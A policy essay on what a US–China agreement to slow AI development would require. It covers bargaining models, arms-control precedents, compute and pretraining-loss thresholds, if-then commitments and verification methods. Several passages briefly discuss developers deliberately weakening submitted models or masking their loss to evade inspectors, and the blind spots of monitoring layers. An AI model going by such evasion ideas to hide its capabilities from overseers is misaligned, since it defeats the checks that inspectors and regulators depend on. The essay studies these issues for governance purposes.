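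A rule that relied on each country to report its own violations would constrain the United States more than China. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement asking for tools to slow down automated AI research. Some of them might expose a secret project at their own company. Chinese employees would take a much greater personal risk by doing the same, so the United States would have less reason to believe a Chinese report than China would have to believe an American one.

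### Different ideas of what the race is about

The Council on Foreign Relations observes that Americans tend to see the contest as a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work and can improve itself. China has put more visible effort into using AI throughout its economy. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* ranks China ahead in adoption, open models, public support and power generation, and the United States ahead in capital and compute.

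*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. A lack of chips could explain this just as well as a lack of interest could. The paper also warns that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep talking about a race.

These beliefs affect how much a government gives up when it makes a promise. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power gives up far more by promising not to build it than one that doubts it is possible. Such differences can help negotiators, because each side can offer to give up what it values less. For example, China might accept a ban on self-improving AI more readily than any limit on AI in factories.

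Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown may soften once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. If a danger appears only above a certain capability, American developers will see it about seven months before Chinese developers do. During those months, Washington would be asking Beijing to stop because of a danger that China had not yet observed.

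Some people in Beijing also see the history of arms control differently. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had spent more than a decade building nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One anonymous remark is weak evidence of policy, but a country that is behind has an obvious reason to ask whether an agreement will help its rival outlast it.

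### Promises made before a shift in power

The leading party could seek the other's consent by promising it a fair share of whatever AI later brings. Fearon and fellow political scientist Robert Powell explained why such promises can fail, even when each side knows the other's strength and aims. A party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to renegotiate, because it will later be able to demand better terms. They called this the commitment problem.

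Suppose A and B share benefits worth 100 a year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. B could force a confrontation now, perhaps with sabotage or a blockade. This would destroy some of the benefits but secure B 30 a year permanently, worth 300 in total. If B waits a year, A's AI will have made A so strong that B could secure only 10 a year. A would then offer only 10 a year, which would be worth 90 to B today. To make waiting worthwhile, A would have to give B 210 this year, but the year's benefits total only 100.

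If power shifts more slowly, the two can reach a deal. Suppose B could still secure 28 a year after waiting a year. That income would be worth 280 then and 252 now, so A would need to give B only 48 this year. Slowing AI down can therefore make a bargain possible even if the leading party keeps its lead.

Either country could turn out to be A. American companies expect AI that speeds up AI research to widen their lead, and they would restart after a temporary freeze with far more compute. China could use the freeze to build up its chip industry. Each government has some reason to think that the other would want new terms when the freeze ended.

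*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an American commitment never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and identifies two obstacles to making it credible. First, a penalty that would hurt the United States today, such as damage to its reputation, might not matter once the country had overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could pretend to be harmless until then. Second, even if today's officials are sincere, their successors may not be.

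Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure that a decisive lead is possible, because the rival then needs less reassurance. The promise may also have to last only until the rival catches up. The safest arrangement would make an attack very difficult or impossible, but they say some ways of doing so depend on technology nobody has built yet.

A trailing party that gets no reassurance might attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which runners-up regularly went to war with the leader. The game is weak evidence about what Beijing would do, because the players risked nothing by going to war, but their reasoning matches the example above.

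### Locked in second place, or allowed to catch up?

People who doubt that China would sign and people who doubt that the United States should sign give nearly opposite reasons. Salib, who wrote his October proposal with Simon Goldstein, thinks China would refuse to be permanently second. Many Americans fear a slowdown would let China overtake the United States.

Anthropic's *2028* gives some support to the Chinese worry. It argues that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when that lead is large. A large lead might well make Washington more relaxed about a slowdown. It would also make a freeze less attractive to Beijing, which would be agreeing to stay one or two years behind instead of about seven months.

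The two fears partly concern different agreements. The table below assumes that China starts seven months behind and that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed.

| Agreement | What happens to the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Both freeze | It stays the same for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Both stop at the same capability | It closes seven months after the United States stops |
| Both advance at half speed | It stays the same in capability but now takes 14 months to cross |
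| Only the United States advances at half speed | It closes after 14 months, or later if China has less to copy |

An equal slowdown therefore doubles the lead measured in time, which Beijing might resent, even though neither side's relative capability changes. Most Americans who oppose slowing down are thinking of a slowdown by the United States alone.

Even then, China might not catch up quickly. The think tank calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute adds 13 months to the American lead. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months. American companies could then give up half of their compute and lose only a quarter of the lead that compute provides.

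China's other strengths would probably not make up the difference soon. According to Qian, of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's large supply of raw data matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will devote 55% of their compute to post-training by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Post-training refines a model after pretraining and needs specialised data, much of which Chinese developers still have to buy.

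These arguments are strongest for a slowdown lasting months. Over five or ten years, China could expand its chip industry enough to undermine them. China could also accept a freeze that kept it in second place much more easily for a year than permanently.

### How much a side payment can change

The two parties in the missile example were identical, and both complied if each step was at least *c*/(*bδ*) times the size of the one before. When the parties differ, each has its own minimum ratio, and the schedule must meet the more reluctant party's.

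Suppose each party loses 1 (*c*) for each unit of its own restraint, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. The leading party gains only 1.2 (*b*) from each unit of the other's restraint, because it has less to fear from the other's weaker systems, while the trailing party gains 3. The leading party will comply only if each step is at least 1/(1.2 × 0.9), or 93%, of the previous one, so the first step can be at most about 7% of the total.

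If the trailing party pays the leading party 0.4 for each unit of restraint, the leading party gains 1.6 per unit instead of 1.2. The trailing party then gives up 1.4 per unit, including the payment it could save by cheating.

| | No payment | Payment of 0.4 per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest first step the leading party would take | 7% | 31% |
| Largest first step the trailing party would take | 63% | 48% |
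| Steps needed to reach 90% of the total | 30 | 7 |
| Value of the agreement to the leading party, if the total is 100 units | 9 | 49 |
| Value of the agreement to the trailing party, if the total is 100 units | 89 | 130 |

The trailing party still complies, and it gains more than it gives up because most of the restraint comes much sooner. China could offer guaranteed supplies of rare earths in return, for example, or access for inspectors.

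The United States might instead have to pay China. If a freeze preserved the American lead, China could be the side that gained only 1.2. Negotiators would need to know which side was closer to refusing, and each would have reason to claim that it was.

### Fixed ratios

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers openly accepted unequal limits. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but settled for 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their western Pacific islands. This concession compensated Japan by making a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew that it would accept 60%.

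The ratio ended a costly race in battleships, but the navies began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers too and enraged many Japanese officers and nationalists. One nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds. Japan began to demand the same ceiling as the other two powers. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the 1922 treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

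The treaty lasted long enough to be useful, and no ratio could have prevented the changes in Japan's government. But the fixed ratio gave the treaty's Japanese opponents a number to campaign against, and it gave a growing power no way to earn a larger share.

According to ChinaTalk, John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, suggested a far harsher ratio for AI in a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary. He proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of American capacity. The United States would pursue this cap through export controls, so China would not have to agree to it. The cap would not slow AI down, because it would rise whenever the United States built more data centres. The 1922 treaty, by contrast, set ceilings in tons and bound the strongest navies as well as the weaker ones.

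### Delayed schedules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later revisions phased out CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of these gases had to meet the same goal but could start about ten years later than other countries.

| CFC consumption | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
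| Frozen | 1989 | 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005 |
| Next cut | None | 85% by 2007 |
| Ended, apart from small exemptions | 1996 | 2010 |

The delay alone did not persuade China and India, which joined only after the industrial countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that would pay for the change. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

This combination worked partly because nobody was competing to have the most CFCs. A few more years of CFCs in Chinese refrigerators harmed the ozone layer but did not give China power over the United States. With AI, seven extra months before a common ceiling would allow China to catch up completely, which is what Washington fears. Delays would suit obligations where extra time gives no such advantage. China could have an extra year to start publishing safety tests, since many of its companies have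 more work to do first.

### A shared laboratory

If the United States and China shared ownership of the most advanced AI, neither would have to accept second place. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.

A joint laboratory could ease the commitment problem if both countries gained new capabilities at the same time. But the United States would have to share methods that China does not yet have, and it could not take them back if the partnership failed. The laboratory would therefore have to start with work that revealed few of these methods. It would also need to be the only laboratory at the frontier, or each government would suspect the other of saving its best ideas for a secret project at home.

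### Chips as a reward

Access to American chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer, and the Trump administration already sells some of that access. Since January 2026 the government has considered licences to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, to China. Under the terms described in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), exports to China may not exceed half of American sales, and the Treasury collects 25%. These terms do not require China to restrain its AI.

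The potential reward is very large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing has reportedly approved purchases only in exceptional cases, although Chinese companies wanted more than two million H200s. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own industry. Chinese companies may therefore value this reward more than their government does.

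Chips also make an awkward reward because the United States cannot take them back if China later breaks the agreement. Rented computing avoids this problem, since the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access at any time. An agreement could grant access month by month, much as Schelling's two parties paid their donations in small instalments.

The November rule restricts such renting by controlling chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China. The threshold, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is the computing power of about 750 H100s, less than 1% of that at Huawei's Horinger site. Data centres that already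 served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, presented it as closing a loophole. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) mentions no steps China could take to have the restriction lifted. The administration did send Beijing a message by releasing the rule just before Trump left for Asia. Bessent had pushed for the rule for months and used it to show resolve before talks on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

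Washington would also have trouble keeping a promise of access. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that chip controls swing between strict and lax because they hurt the companies that the country relies on for its lead. In 2022, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm each made more than 20% of their sales in China. These companies lobby to loosen strict controls, and members of Congress push to tighten lax ones. One bill would give Congress 30 days to block any licence for advanced chips. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably fear that access offered by one president would end with the next scandal or election. Bloomfield and Gordon suggest tax credits for the affected companies, which would make controls more stable. The credits would also make it easier for Washington to keep to a deal.

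### The threat to throttle

Goldstein and Salib would instead rely on a threat to throttle China's AI development. That would depend on what Chinese developers get from abroad, mainly chips, rented computing and the output of American models. American companies have already acted against distillation, which uses their models' output to train other models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

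Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 50 and a mutual slowdown at 45, so it refuses the slowdown. If throttling by the United States would reduce the value of racing to 35, China does better by accepting. But if China expects the United States to keep throttling it after it signs, the slowdown might be worth only 30, and China will refuse again. The threat of throttling therefore works only if China believes the United States won't throttle it after it signs.

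American officials currently justify chip controls as a way to stay ahead, and Amodei proposed in his September essay to keep them alongside a slowdown. On those terms, China would face the controls whether or not it agreed to slow down, so they would give it no extra reason to agree.

Beijing can also retaliate against throttling. It controls rare earths that the United States needs for precision weapons and drones, and the American AI boom depends on many Chinese data-centre components, as the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China has also become less dependent on the American market, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, so tariff threats are less effective than in Trump's first term. Suddenly trying to cut off all foreign compute could end the trade truce before any talks on AI began. A small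 cut that Washington promised to reverse after a specific Chinese step would be more credible and less risky. The November rule could serve this purpose, because officials can raise its threshold or grant more licences without sending China any chips.

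## What should an AI commitment limit, and what should switch it on?

The danger of an AI model comes from what it can do, but governments can count chips far more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities. The best compromise is probably to limit something countable, such as the compute used in a training run, and to use capability tests to decide when to tighten the limit. Drafters also have to choose the condition that switches the commitment on. A badly chosen condition may never be met, in which case every government keeps its commitment without having to do anything.

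| What the agreement limits | Can inspectors count it? | How closely does it track danger? | How soon does it go out of date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Mostly | Loosely, since the same chips run harmless services | Within a few years |
| Training compute | Yes, with access to data-centre records | Fairly well at first | Within months |
| Pretraining loss | Only if they can run the model themselves | Fairly well, but it misses later training | Slowly |
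| Measured capabilities | No, they get test scores that experts dispute | Closely, if the tests are good | The tests do, often within a year |
| AI that does AI research | Hardly | Closely, for the danger of runaway development | Slowly |
| Military uses | Hardly | Closely, but only for dangers in war | Slowly |

### Chips and training compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, quotes an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find large data centres, governments can refuse to let particular buyers have chips, and both can count the chips.

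A cap on chips is crude because developers keep finding ways to do more with each one. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips would otherwise triple every year, while better methods make each operation six times as productive. Its effective compute would grow 18-fold a year, or sixfold if the stock were frozen. If capability rises by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, the freeze would slow progress by a little over a third. The real effect would probably be larger, since researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

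A compute threshold is more selective because it applies only to large training runs, and a developer knows before starting a run whether it will exceed the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a since-revoked order by President Biden required companies to report runs above 10²⁶.

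The models that fit under a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years.

The smaller run is also much easier to hide. If each Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the original run needs about 32,000 chips for three months. Two years later, about 900 would be enough, not many more than the roughly 750 at which the US government's November rule begins to restrict rented computing.

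To keep catching the same capability, the parties would have to halve the threshold every four to five months. One draft treaty in the review provides for a meeting at least once a year, but after a year the threshold could be six times too high. Other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 35%. Rival governments are unlikely to renegotiate that often, so they could write an automatic cut of 14% a month into the text. But if efficiency grew only threefold a year, the threshold would be four times too low after two years and would catch many harmless projects.

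Developers have already released advanced models that fall below older compute thresholds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that many used far fewer. Biden's rule, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, would therefore have missed most of these models.

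Compute can also fall while capability rises. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should count only pretraining or also the refinement that follows. The choice matters more every year, because leading American developers now use about half of their compute for that later stage.

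### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that drifts less. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing developers by their pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. This loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 40%. That probability rises to 47% at a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

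Developers cannot get around a loss limit by becoming more efficient, because a better training method lowers the loss just as more chips do. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and to cross it only when they can monitor their models well enough.

Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss, though. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Negotiators would have to choose a loss limit without knowing which abilities it would prevent.

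Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's combined score across many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

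A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported that Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models. If a treaty limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

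The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, added that different companies' model losses are hard to compare because each company divides text into pieces differently and trains on different data. An inspector could partly solve this by running every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character. A company that wanted to look weak could still submit a model it had deliberately made worse.

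Tests of what the finished model can do measure the danger more directly. But results can change with the wording of a question, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also give better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. A model that fails a biology exam probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but passing does not show that it can.

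A capability limit is also hard to apply before training, because the developer can only forecast what a run will produce. By the time testers find a forbidden ability, somebody could already steal the model. This is the main reason to keep a compute threshold despite its drift. The threshold can work as a first filter, selecting the runs that testers should examine while training is still under way.

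### Limits on research and on military use

Pachocki, Amodei and Kaplan are all particularly worried about AI that builds its own successors. A limit on such research would address their worry directly but would be hard for negotiators to define. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and takes part in more than 90% of it. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would therefore stop nearly all of that work. A ban on research that AI leads would depend on what "leads" means, and Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself.

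Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a softer rule in which governments would define the level at which automated research becomes severely risky. Companies that passed it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest projects into making automation safer or spreading existing AI. This would leave much useful work unrestricted, but a foreign inspector would struggle to tell whether a company had moved its best researchers or only renamed their projects. A compulsory wait before a new model may do AI research, like Anthropic's 14 days, is easier to define because it has a start and an end.

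Limits on military use can stay the same as AI models change. A rule that a person must approve every nuclear launch, for example, applies whichever model advises that person. But such rules are hard to check, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show whether a military AI system would behave dangerously in a crisis. Military limits would also not cover civilian models, including any that helped terrorists or escaped their developers' control.

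### Can anyone count and cap a general technology?

Some critics reject arms control for AI altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They see AI as a general capability, like industrial strength. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email campaign or design a protein, and the building would look the same to an inspector in each case.

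This is a good argument against limits on models and uses, but a much weaker one against limits on hardware. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar difficulty, because centrifuges can enrich uranium for both power stations and bombs. The 2015 deal with Iran still capped the number of centrifuges. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit likewise do not need to know what a model is being used for.

Dodge and Hochberg say computing hours cannot be capped, yet they urge Washington to control advanced chips, the tools that make them, access through the cloud and even chips already abroad. Officials who could enforce those controls against China's wishes could surely count chips with its consent. Dodge and Hochberg concede that people evade the current controls, and mention three men whom Singapore charged over false claims about where AI servers were going. Smuggling would weaken a treaty too, so it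 is hardly a reason to prefer export controls.

Their other argument is that American courts and companies would obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, as they say the Soviet Union did. If they are right, a cap on something inspectors can't count would be worse than no cap, because only one side would keep it. That is a reason to begin with hardware and delay limits on research or use until inspectors know how to check them.

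The objection is right that a strict chip ceiling would deprive both countries of useful AI, since it would apply to cancer projects as well as cyberweapons. A threshold for single training runs does less damage because it doesn't restrict smaller models or everyday services.

### Commitments that wait for a danger

One way to reduce that cost is to impose a limit only when a model shows a dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready.

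In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could give an educated amateur a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagined this person having about $50,000 and six months but no special training. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably refused to help with such weapons, and would have to protect its weights from terrorists.

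People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same conditional commitment. Those who expect danger soon think the commitment will bind soon, while sceptics think it will require little beyond some testing. It could therefore suit a government that doubts superintelligence is possible.

Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into an outline for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the United States and China would both have to join. One of its two triggers is a compute threshold. The countries' AI safety institutes, mostly public bodies that test models, would set and revise it. Any developer above the threshold would have to let the institutes test the model during training and examine its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management.

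The second trigger applies if the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Its government must then make sure that development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Unlike several other proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory to work above the threshold. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they used, and inspectors might visit data centres.

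Under the outline, the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if they determine that it does pose one. The outline does not specify what happens when they reach neither conclusion, which is where it most needs to be clear.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. A treaty could address such cases by requiring a pause until the institutes are convinced that the risk is low. This would stop some harmless models, but it would give developers a reason to find better evidence.

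Slow testing can also cause the trigger to come too late. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. During a one-year study, capabilities would grow more than threefold in software and fivefold in cybersecurity. To act in time on cyberattacks, the parties would have to set the trigger at about a fifth of the level they feared. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold safety margin in its own tests, but dropped the number in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the margin should be.

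The party that would have to pause may also be the one that runs the tests. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, secrecy might mean that each country's institute can run the most thorough tests only on its own companies' models. A Chinese institute would then decide whether China had to pause, and an American institute would decide for the United States.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much room that leaves for judgment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when it determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that concluding a model had not reached an earlier version of this threshold took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

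In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own work. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that the company had apparently crossed its threshold. Anthropic had redacted much of the study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own assessment in the following weeks.

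An honest assessor could have reached either answer, because METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible, and its baseline period differs from the one in the policy. But the company controlled what outsiders could publish and decided whether its own obligations applied. A government in that position would have an even stronger motive to find that its models fell just short of the threshold.

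### Commitments that wait for others to join

A state that fears being the only one to stop can insist that its promise takes effect only when others have made the same promise. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These were the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors, so the list covered nearly every country that might build a bomb.

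Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The list gave every state on it a veto. Even if each of the 44 states had independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would have been about 10%. Some also had reason to wait. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China had little to gain by ratifying first, and Russia said it withdrew its ratification to match the American position. India had objected from the start that the list put it under pressure to join.

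The treaty has still been useful. A worldwide network of sensors already monitors for explosions, and the only states that openly tested a weapon between 1996 and 2025 were the three that had not signed. But no country can demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by starting its checks at once and delaying only the limit until other countries join.

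It should also name as few states as possible. If it named only the United States and China, and each had the same 95% chance of joining, there would be a 90% chance that both joined. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs named no states and took effect once at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no small producer could block it. That formula would not help much between the United States and China, because neither would accept a serious limit unless the other did too.

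### Commitments that last only while rivals behave

AI companies have recently had to decide whether their safety promises should depend on what their competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that until 2026, Anthropic was committed to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. That commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

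On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its unconditional pledge to pause. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. That is true of the unconditional pledge, but the new policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

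| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it at least matches their safety |
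| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not require Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless competitor, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but competitors cannot rely on it doing so.

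Karnofsky had already suggested in 2024 that early commitments include "escape clauses" for a developer whose less careful rival was about to overtake it. Such a clause makes a promise easier to keep, but rivals will also know that they can cancel the promise by racing.

Another weakness is that Anthropic, as it admits in the appendix, often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor close to a highly capable model, but most leading Chinese developers had published no safety test results as of 2025. One secretive company could therefore release Anthropic from the promise, even if all the others behaved well.

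If every company copied the second promise, each could wait for the rest to adopt strong safeguards first. Osgood's GRIT was meant to end this kind of deadlock.

The states that joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations avoided this deadlock because the ban on gas bound them from the first day. An AI agreement could work the same way. Both countries would accept a compute limit on the same date, and each would stay bound unless the other exceeded it. A government that wanted to escape the limit would then need evidence that its rival had violated it, not just a lack of evidence that its rival had complied.

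## What can each side check about the other's AI development?

The United States and China can each find the other's largest data centres without permission. If they admitted each other's inspectors, they could also count the chips and confirm that some are switched off. Neither can yet verify what thousands of running chips are computing. Engineers tested several ways to verify this in 2026, but only on setups of between one chip and a few racks of servers.

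Verification means collecting and judging evidence that a party is complying. In September David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said of a deal with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His claim about verification is roughly right for a promise to run only certain kinds of work on AI chips, but wrong for a promise to turn off a large data centre.

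### Three claims and six kinds of evidence

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three things a state might want to establish about a rival: where its AI chips are, that the known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that the results of its model tests are genuine. Establishing the second is of little use without the first, because the rival could carry out the forbidden run on chips the other state doesn't know about.

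*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence. Three come from equipment: security features inside the chips, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three come from people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Satellite images and public records supplement them.

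Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But they might not fail independently, because taps and sensors can't monitor a building that inspectors don't know about, and chips without the right security features provide no data. A hidden data centre might therefore be detectable only by the three human layers. Even if those failed independently, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time.

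| Method | Claim it can support | What it cannot show | Access it needs | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and power records | A large data centre is here | What it computes, or where small sites are | None for images | In use |
| Intelligence agencies | Almost anything a source knows | That they have missed nothing | No consent | In use |
| Chip register | Who holds how many chips | What the chips did, or where unregistered chips are | Factory and sales records | Proposed, though partial records exist |
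| Data-centre inspections | Declared chips are present, or switched off | Undeclared sites, or the content of computations | Entry and cameras | Proposed for AI, but ready to use |
| Current or power sensors | Chips are doing the declared kind of work | Which model they are running | Sensors on the servers | Prototype |
| Network taps and re-running work | The declared work is what actually ran | Work at other sites | Taps, stored data and secure computers | Prototype |
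| Attestation by the chip | This chip ran this program | Anything, if someone has tampered with the chip | Suitable chips | On sale for small jobs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff know of a violation | That silent staff have nothing to report | Private contact with staff | Ready, but no US–China scheme |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and tests its models | Secret projects elsewhere | Offices, internal systems and staff | In use at Anthropic, pilots at OpenAI |

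### Finding the chips

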